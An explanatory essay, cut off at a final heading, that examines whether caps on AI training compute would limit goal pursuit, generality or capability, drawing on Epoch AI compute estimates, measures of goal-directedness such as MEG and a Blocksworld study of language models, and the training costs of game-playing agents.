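# What training compute limits in AI systems: agency, generality and capability

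## Training compute and the question of what it limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some proposals for governing AI would set a legal limit on it, called a compute cap, so that AI systems remain tools that people can control. Such a cap works only if the property that makes a system dangerous takes a lot of compute to produce, and it isn't obvious that it does.

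A cap on training compute would restrict large language models but not Swift, a 2023 controller that flies racing drones. Many times a second, Swift picks the command that should get the drone through the next gate sooner. It can't do anything except race, and training it took very little compute. A large language model takes an enormous amount of compute to train and holds a great deal of information about chemistry, contract law and how to write to a landlord. But it produces no output until someone prompts it, and its aim then usually comes from the prompt. The cap would therefore cover the dangerous system if the danger lies in broad knowledge, but not if it lies in pursuing goals.

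### Aguirre's three properties

The question comes up most directly in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that could replace people. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high levels of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (skill at mental work). The combination worries him because it is what makes humans so effective and would let companies replace them wholesale. A chess program that beats every human but can only play chess doesn't have all three. He wants more systems that lack the full combination, provided that people can control them, and he calls these "Tool AI".

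His "autonomy" covers two things, which the drone case shows are distinct. Agency, or goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system chooses its actions, over a sequence of steps, for their effect on a goal. Autonomy in a stricter sense is acting without step-by-step human direction, which depends on both the system and how people deploy it. A racing drone has the same agency whether or not somebody stands by with a kill switch. His "intelligence" is close to capability, the level of skill a system reaches on a given task.

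The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, lists four measures: standardized tracking of compute, hard caps on it, strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and safety standards that get stricter as capability and risk increase. The caps would cover running a model as well as training it. Aguirre favors controlling compute because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, so inspectors could work through the supply chain. But the caps would restrict an input that is supposed to track autonomy, generality and capability, the properties that the liability rules address directly.

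Aguirre acknowledges that training compute is an inexact measure of a model's abilities. For a given model design, he writes, more training compute reliably improves clearly defined scores, but its link to general abilities is looser, and better data or algorithms can substitute for some of the compute. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, similarly calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

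For language models, the proxy works fairly well. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small for a quantity that varies by factors of thousands. But the tests, such as MMLU and GPQA, are sets of multiple-choice exam questions, so the correlation is between compute and a mixture of knowledge and skill. They don't measure whether a model pursues goals. Epoch also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the relationship may be different for models that do much of their computing after training, while they work on an answer.

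### How the two kinds of system learn

Swift and a language model are both neural networks. Each consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time to improve some score. The two differ mainly in what raises that score.

Reinforcement learning scores actions by their consequences. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and observes the result. At some point it receives a reward, a number that the designers have tied to success, such as passing a gate or winning a game. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the actions that led to reward more likely. After a very large number of attempts, often in a simulator, this produces a policy, a learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The agent generates its own data by trying things, so nobody has to supply examples of good play. The reward defines the goal from the start.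 A Go program trained on winning learns to select moves that win, and the process gives it no other purpose.

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model, scores the model on its predictions. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns probabilities to the next token based on the ones before it, and training adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow AI, because the text contains the products of many different tasks and a model has to acquire some ability at those tasks to predict the text well. Some people have used that label because predicting the next token sounds like a narrow task. Pretraining does not give the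 model a standing goal of the kind that a reward gives a Go program.

Developers normally combine the two methods, following pretraining with a round of reinforcement learning that makes the model more helpful and better at particular tasks. So a finished language model has had some training toward goals. Aguirre calls the idea that AI can't have goals of its own "absolute nonsense". He thinks current chat models rarely show such goals because developers train them out, and that developers could as easily train them in.

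### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second. A machine running at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

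C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the training procedure calculates how changing each parameter would have changed the score, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same data several times, D includes its tokens each time.

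Take Llama 3.1, the largest version of which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, after training on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's entry in the table *Compute-intensive models* gives this sum next to the figure in Meta's own paper, and the two agree.

The rule needs an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N counts only the parameters in use, so a model can have far more parameters than its training compute would suggest. A model stores what it learned in its parameters, so this matters for any argument that a cap on compute also caps stored knowledge. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final training run, excluding the experiments before it. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its development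 as a whole probably took more.

### From a drone controller to the frontier

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025. The last column is simple division.

| System | Year | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2013 | Plays Atari video games | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| Swift | 2023 | Races a drone | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
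| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Plays Go | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 12,000 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Plays StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Language model | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Language model | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 400 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Language model | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 9 billion |

An ordinary laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the newsletter Transformer. At that speed, it would take about fourteen hours to train Swift and fifteen million years to train Grok 4.

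Many of these figures are estimates. Epoch grades its entries, and the true value for those in the lowest grade, which includes GPT-4, could be 31 times higher or lower. Its figure for GPT-4.5 more than tripled, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ in a mid-2025 list to 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the later table. The broad comparison still holds. Even if the estimates for Swift and Grok 4 were both wrong by a factor of 31, in the directions that bring them closest together, Grok 4 would still have taken about ten million times as much compute.

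xAI's Grok 4 also had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's current summary. Larger runs have probably happened since, because the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable at any given date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run one year after Grok 4 would take around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This extrapolation should carry less weight than the published estimates, particularly since GPT-5 used less training compute than an older flagship model.

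In mid-2025, Epoch searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and identified 33. All were video generators or language models, some of which also handle images and sound. Epoch also looked for game-playing systems trained with that much compute and found none. AlphaStar, the game-playing system with the most training compute in Epoch's table, was trained with about one-ninetieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

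The table alone can't establish that pursuing goals takes little compute and breadth takes a lot. Swift and GPT-4 differ in agency, breadth, level of skill and the kind of data they learned from, so any of these could explain the gap in compute. No game player exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP partly because of budgets. A company can sell a better language model to millions of customers, and there is no comparable market for a better StarCraft player. AlphaStar is also an exception to the pattern, since it plays a single game but its training took about a third as much compute as GPT-3's.

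### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis that the drone and the language model suggest comes in three parts:

1. Goal pursuit in a fixed domain is cheap to train.
2. Generality and world knowledge (facts about people, places, techniques and institutions) are expensive to train.
3. A compute cap therefore limits generality and world knowledge, and does not limit goal pursuit.

The claim that goal pursuit takes little training compute is much weaker if it holds only for easy domains. A race track is a small world with quick feedback, while StarCraft has a larger world and slower feedback. One possible reply is that AlphaStar's compute went into skill, since a weak StarCraft program may be trying to win just as persistently as a strong one. If so, agency takes little compute even in hard domains, and capability takes much more. But an agent that pursues its goal incompetently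 is also less worrying, so the claim is less alarming when defended this way.

How much training compute generality requires depends partly on the methods and data available at the time. Aguirre himself notes that improvements in either can reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A model might also look facts up when it needs them, and so have less to store. If the compute needed for broad competence fell by a factor of ten, a fixed FLOP cap would allow systems that it previously excluded.

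The conclusion about caps could be false even if both premises are true, because a developer need not get knowledge and goal pursuit from the same training run. Someone could train a general model to just under the cap, then add goal pursuit, which by hypothesis takes little compute. The result would be a legal general agent, and the low compute needed for agency would have helped it get around the cap. Computation at run time offers another way around a limit on training. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, more than AlphaGo Zero used in its whole training. He also wants a cap on operation, which would have to account for this run-time computation.

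If all three claims hold, a cap on training compute does roughly what Aguirre hopes. It limits the broad systems but not the drone controllers. He wouldn't count that as a defect, since his examples of Tool AI include competent agents that are narrow and controllable. Anyone who thinks a narrow agent could cause a catastrophe by itself has much less reason to be satisfied with the cap.

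## Defining and measuring agency, generality and capability separately

To find out whether agency takes less compute than generality, researchers need to measure agency, generality and capability separately. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of methods for evaluating agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that the word "agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI uses it for systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that finishes a task by following a fixed script might fit the first definition but not the second.

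### Four dimensions of an AI agent

One way to avoid the disagreement is to treat agency as several properties that come in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws four dimensions from them, each rated from 0 to 5.

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. The scale, which they adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from a system that does only what its user dictates to one that needs no oversight at all.
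- Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters to people. A system with limited control over physical objects gets the same level, 3, as one with complete control over a simulation.
- Goal complexity starts with a single goal that the system pursues directly. At level 3 the system can break a goal into subgoals, and at level 5 it can generate goals of its own.
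- Generality runs from one task (level 1) through a family of related tasks (level 2) and several different domains (level 3) to everything the human mind can do (level 5).

They then assigned levels to four systems: AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program; Waymo's driverless car system; ChatGPT-3.5, which only chats; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model from Anthropic that could also use tools such as a web browser.

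| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

These levels are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgments rather than measurements. They rate the Waymo car above ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except generality, as one would expect if generality can vary independently of the others. They rate Claude with tools one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension except generality, where the two tie. The two models also had different training, so tools may not explain the whole gap. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can change a great deal with the tools and environment people give it. A count of training FLOP would not reflect that change, because it happens after training.

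The profiles leave out agency, in the sense of choosing actions for their effect on a goal, and skill. Both matter for a compute cap. AlphaGo beat the best human players, but nothing in its row reflects this. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher level for goal complexity than AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo selects every move for its effect on winning and ChatGPT-3.5 answers a prompt and stops. The goal-complexity scale ranks how complicated a goal a system can handle, which depends partly on skill and breadth.

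Agency needs its own measure because a system's breadth and skill don't determine how much agency it has. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and for many proteins its predictions come close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. It has great skill, but almost no breadth and very little agency. A researcher enters a sequence, AlphaFold returns a structure, and the researcher decides what to do next. Training reduced the error in its predictions, but the finished program doesn't take a series of steps toward a goal. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is roughly as narrow and as skilled, but it has more agency because it works toward a win over a hundred moves or more.

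### Separating breadth from skill

Many definitions of intelligence combine breadth and skill. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 of them into one sentence, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their mathematical version, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum:

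Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Because Υ is a sum over environments, an agent that does fairly well in many of them can also get the same score as one that does superbly in a few simple ones.

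Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They start by ordering tasks by difficulty, h, and plotting the system's average performance at each difficulty, ψ(h), on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on the curve's shape. A perfectly general system, on their account, solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, however low that difficulty is. A modest assistant that reliably does all the easy things is therefore more general than a brilliant specialist that fails at some of them. They define generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of the curve. One formula for spread that fits their description is

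S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

When the curve is a perfect step, S is zero and generality is at its maximum. For a curve that falls from 1 to 0 without rising, S is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the system starts to fail.

Suppose three invented systems attempt five tasks of rising difficulty, and let each score stand for one unit of difficulty:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
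|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Patchy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

All three have the same average and the same capability (Ψ = 3). But if the next job consists entirely of tasks like the first two, Steady will score 1.0, Patchy 0.6 and Specialist 0.5. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the general argument that you can't predict a system's score on a different mix of difficulties from its average alone. The paper's formula for spread is less useful here because it measures the width of the range over which a system succeeds. Under that formula, a system that solved everything up to difficulty 3 would become less general if it also learned to solve difficulty 4.

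Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to real results and found that greater generality did not always come with greater capability. On problems that involve continuing a series of letters, one human had more generality but less capability than a computer program. On a different test, simple reinforcement learners as a group had more generality than humans and about the same capability.

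That second result is possible because the measure covers only the tasks in the test. A Go program would look highly general on a test of Go positions if it got all the easier ones right. A test has to include many kinds of task to measure breadth in Aguirre's sense. The result also depends on how the evaluators rank difficulty. They can rank tasks by features such as size, or by the share of other systems that solve them, and the two methods may give different curves.

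Chollet has a different complaint about skill, which bears more directly on compute. He argues that a developer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge beforehand. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program may play well only because of its data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. To measure this, he designed a set of puzzles called ARC, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI test.

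If Chollet is right, the size of a training run is a poor guide to the minimum compute a skill requires. Two systems with equal skill may have needed very different amounts of experience to acquire it, so a more efficient learner could match a present-day system with less compute. Efficiency in Chollet's sense also differs from generality as the curve measures it, since a system could have a wide and even set of skills that took an enormous amount of experience to acquire.

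### Goal-directedness as a way to predict behavior

A low score on any of these tests could mean that the system lacked the skill or that it wasn't pursuing the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of goal pursuit called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do.

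The calculation starts from a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, from terrible to perfect, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of model agents which pursue the goal with varying competence and have no other pattern in their behavior. MEG is the amount by which the best of these models beats pure chance in predicting the real system's choices:

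MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the model policies. D runs over the system's decisions, s_D is what it observes before each one, and n_D is the number of options it has. E_π means the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

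MEG is zero when the system acts at random or when its actions can't affect the goal. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the full 0.69, since the cheese's location predicts its behavior just as well. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, which makes it hard to compare a mouse in a corridor with a Go program.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a corner while wind pushes it toward a cliff. When they made agents that usually chose the best move choose at random increasingly often, MEG fell toward zero, as it should. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for that goal fell even though the agents still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it.

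MEG doesn't measure breadth, but skill does affect its score. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try as hard as it could and still go the right way only 80% of the time. It would get the same 0.19 as a mouse with an excellent sense of smell and little interest in cheese. The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way scores as perfectly goal-directed toward performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. They also warn that the calculation may be impractical in environments much more complicated than a grid.

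### Effort relative to ability: the Blocksworld study

The mouse with the poor sense of smell would do better on a score that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised. It compares what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully. For example, if the task is to build a tall tower and random building gives 14 cm, a model that could build 18 cm but builds 17 cm scores 3/4. A weaker model that builds 16 cm, the most it can manage, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

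The hard part is estimating R*. Everitt and colleagues did it with Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks on it, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model works in text. It can reason before each command, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another, and the program replies with the result. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model can repeat them as often as it wants. There were four tasks:

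- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring to find out which are tallest.
- Cognitive Effort: given the exact heights, state how to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and Execute: solve the same problem and then build the towers, while 20% of commands turn into random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the replies.
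- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Each task has parts that the researchers could test separately. For Information Gathering, they asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times. Each simulation added errors of that size to the real heights and built a tower from the two blocks that looked tallest. R* is the average height of these towers. A model that fell short of R* did worse than its measuring ability allowed.

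The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task and subtask. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best but seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was too small to be sure.

The models' most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

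Goal-directedness scores differed from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high goal-directedness scores on it, because they built about as well in the full task as in the building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models in the full task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

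The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait. Two further tests gave partly similar rankings. One counted the measurements each model took in the simple height test, and its ranking matched except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other tested whether the models would rebuild a tower after it fell down, and its ranking matched except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its capability.

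To test whether models get worse as a conversation gets longer, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length wasn't the main cause of their poorer results on that task.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. A model may be able to do each part of a task but lack the planning ability to see how the parts fit together. The transcripts suggest that this was rare, although in three tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may also train models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that measures once and moves on could be balancing the goal in the prompt against those habits, and the study measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt.

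The study's main contribution to the question of what compute limits is its score, because a weak system can still count as fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in one toy environment, so their results can't establish how agency and skill vary together in language models generally. They also didn't relate their scores to training compute. The method would be hard to apply to Swift, because drone racing doesn't divide easily into parts that can be tested separately and put back together.

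### Doubts about measuring agency at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They contend that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, so it depends on both the model and the system.

Variations on the mouse example show some limits of MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. Its MEG score is zero, but no mouse could score higher in that maze, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in one maze may fit all three goals. If a second mouse competes with the first, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation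 soon becomes too large to carry out.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

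MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism. They describe MEG as the evidence of goals that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low value doesn't prove a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a score adjusted for ability could in theory handle some of their odd cases, and that such measures can be useful in practice if people are open about the assumptions.

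The objection only slightly weakens comparisons of training compute, since researchers can fix the goal and the environment in advance. Swift took the same compute to train whether its goal is to win races or just to pass gates quickly. The choice of goal matters more for predicting what a system will do somewhere new, where a system that seeks one particular piece of cheese will behave differently from one that seeks any cheese. The objection would also cause problems for a law that limited agency directly, because a developer could dispute the regulator's choice of goal and test environment, neither of which affects a FLOP count.

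It is also unclear whether systems like Swift are agents at all. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, prefers to assess agency on several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons, rather than give a yes-or-no answer. A simple learner could rank high on some of these and low on others.

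Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set a stricter standard. They think an agent must be autonomous and goal-directed, and that its actions must also follow rationally from its beliefs and preferences in a way an observer can trace. A neural network like Swift's, which turns observations into commands without explicit beliefs, would have trouble meeting this standard.

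But the stricter standard doesn't obviously mean that agency requires much compute. Wilson and colleagues use a simulated two-step maze with three actions to illustrate it, and even there they distinguish systems with no agency from systems with a lot. If Swift isn't an agent in their sense, the claim that agency requires little compute can be restated as a claim about goal-directed behavior. That claim would matter just as much for a compute cap, because a drone that reliably reaches its target is equally dangerous whether or not it has beliefs.

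## What game-playing agents cost to train

Games are a good test of whether an agent can be trained cheaply to pursue a goal in a fixed domain. The goal is to win, the rules determine whether an agent has won, and human champions provide a standard of skill. Training costs vary enormously. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, took less than $150 of cloud computing to train. DeepNash, a 2022 program for the board game Stratego, took millions of dollars' worth of computing and still lost to the best human players.

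### How self-play works

Most of these agents learn by self-play, which means practicing against copies of themselves. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an especially plain version of it. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players raise armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own territory and the cells next to it. Training repeats four steps:

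1. Play. One neural network controls both sides. It gives each possible move a probability, and the program draws its moves from those probabilities. At first they are close to arbitrary.
2. Score. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1. Territory and captured castles earn nothing.
3. Update. The network also predicts who will win, so the program can tell which moves turned out better than expected. Training makes those moves more likely and disappointing ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.
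4. Play again. The updated network takes both sides in the next batch of games, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner.

The process has trouble getting started because the bases on a full-size map are at least 17 steps apart, and a network that moves at random almost never finds the enemy's. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance each time the network could beat a random player in 60% of test games.

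Training the agent took seven days on four GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. It then ranked first on the game's public ladder in all ten weekly standings over two months. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, while running on a laptop's ordinary processor.

### What search adds

The Generals.io agent moves as soon as its network has produced the probabilities. Other agents look ahead first, which researchers call search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, searches during training as well as in matches. From each position it tries promising lines of play, uses the network to judge the resulting positions, and favors the moves that turned out well. These moves are better than the network's first guesses, so training teaches the network to guess them directly. The next search then uses the improved network. *Scaling Scaling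 Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that repeating this can take a network from random to superhuman play.

Search is harder when players hide information. In chess, the best move depends only on the position, but in Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so the value of an attack depends on what the enemy piece is likely to be. That likelihood depends on how the opponent would have moved other kinds of piece, so a bluff works only if the player doesn't bluff too often.

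In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to predict the hidden pieces. Before each move, their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, samples arrangements of those pieces that fit what it has seen. It plays each candidate move forward by up to 40 moves, averages the results and adjusts its probabilities once before choosing.

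Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a gap that gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 67%. It also made each move take about 300 times as long to compute, up from 0.004 to 1.26 seconds on one GPU. Most of the agent's strength came from the network, which without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players in Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego.

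### Counting the games as well as the learning

Self-play makes training compute harder to count because the agent has to produce its own data. Epoch AI's table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* gives about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 250 times as much.

The details in DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero explain the gap. The largest version of the network had about 47 million parameters and needed around 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to evaluate one Go position. It learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and learning from a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it:

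Learning: 3.1 × 10⁶ × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

To produce those positions, the program played 29 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each simulation evaluates one position, the total is:

Playing: 2.9 × 10⁷ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch's figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute matches the learning alone, and generating the self-play games took about 500 times as much. Counting both, the training used more compute than Aguirre estimates o3 used on one ARC-AGI puzzle, rather than less. A compute cap would have to include self-play explicitly, or it would miss nearly all the compute in a run like this one.

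The table below uses the fuller count for AlphaGo Zero. The figure for OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the team video game Dota 2, is OpenAI's own estimate, and the AlphaStar figure is Epoch's. The Generals.io figure is a rough calculation from the published settings: about 80 billion positions, each taking 2 × 10⁹ FLOP to evaluate, with further learning on a quarter of them.

The entries marked "ceiling" assume that the hardware ran at top speed throughout, so the true values are lower, probably several times lower. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports 12,400 processor-core hours for Pluribus. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs for the Go program KataGo. Training Ataraxos took 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days for the network that predicts hidden pieces.

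| Agent | Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | under 10¹⁹ (ceiling) | no neural network | Beat top professionals |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | Generals.io | 3 × 10²⁰ (estimate) | 15 million | Beat the two strongest humans |
| KataGo (2019) | Go | under 7 × 10²¹ (ceiling) | about 24 million | Surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program |
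| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | about 10²² (ceiling) | — | Beat a four-time world champion, 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10²² (estimate) | 159 million | Beat the world champions |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10²³ (estimate) | 139 million | Ranked above 99.8% of human players |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 3 × 10²³ (estimate) | 47 million | Beat earlier versions that had defeated human champions |
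| Pokémon Red agent (2025) | Pokémon Red | — | 2 million | Completed about a fifth of the game at best |

### Are these costs modest?

The training runs for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar were among the largest of their day. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. The two agents' runs look small now only because language models have grown so much. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and 4,500 times as much as AlphaStar.

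The cheaper agents needed little compute. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train at 2025 prices, and its developers built it on university computers. Even the upper bound on its training compute is about 1/45,000 of Grok 4's. The Generals.io agent used less than a millionth of Grok 4's compute. These figures leave out the experiments before the final run, but someone who copies a published method can skip most of those, and both teams have released their code.

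### Why the costs differ so much

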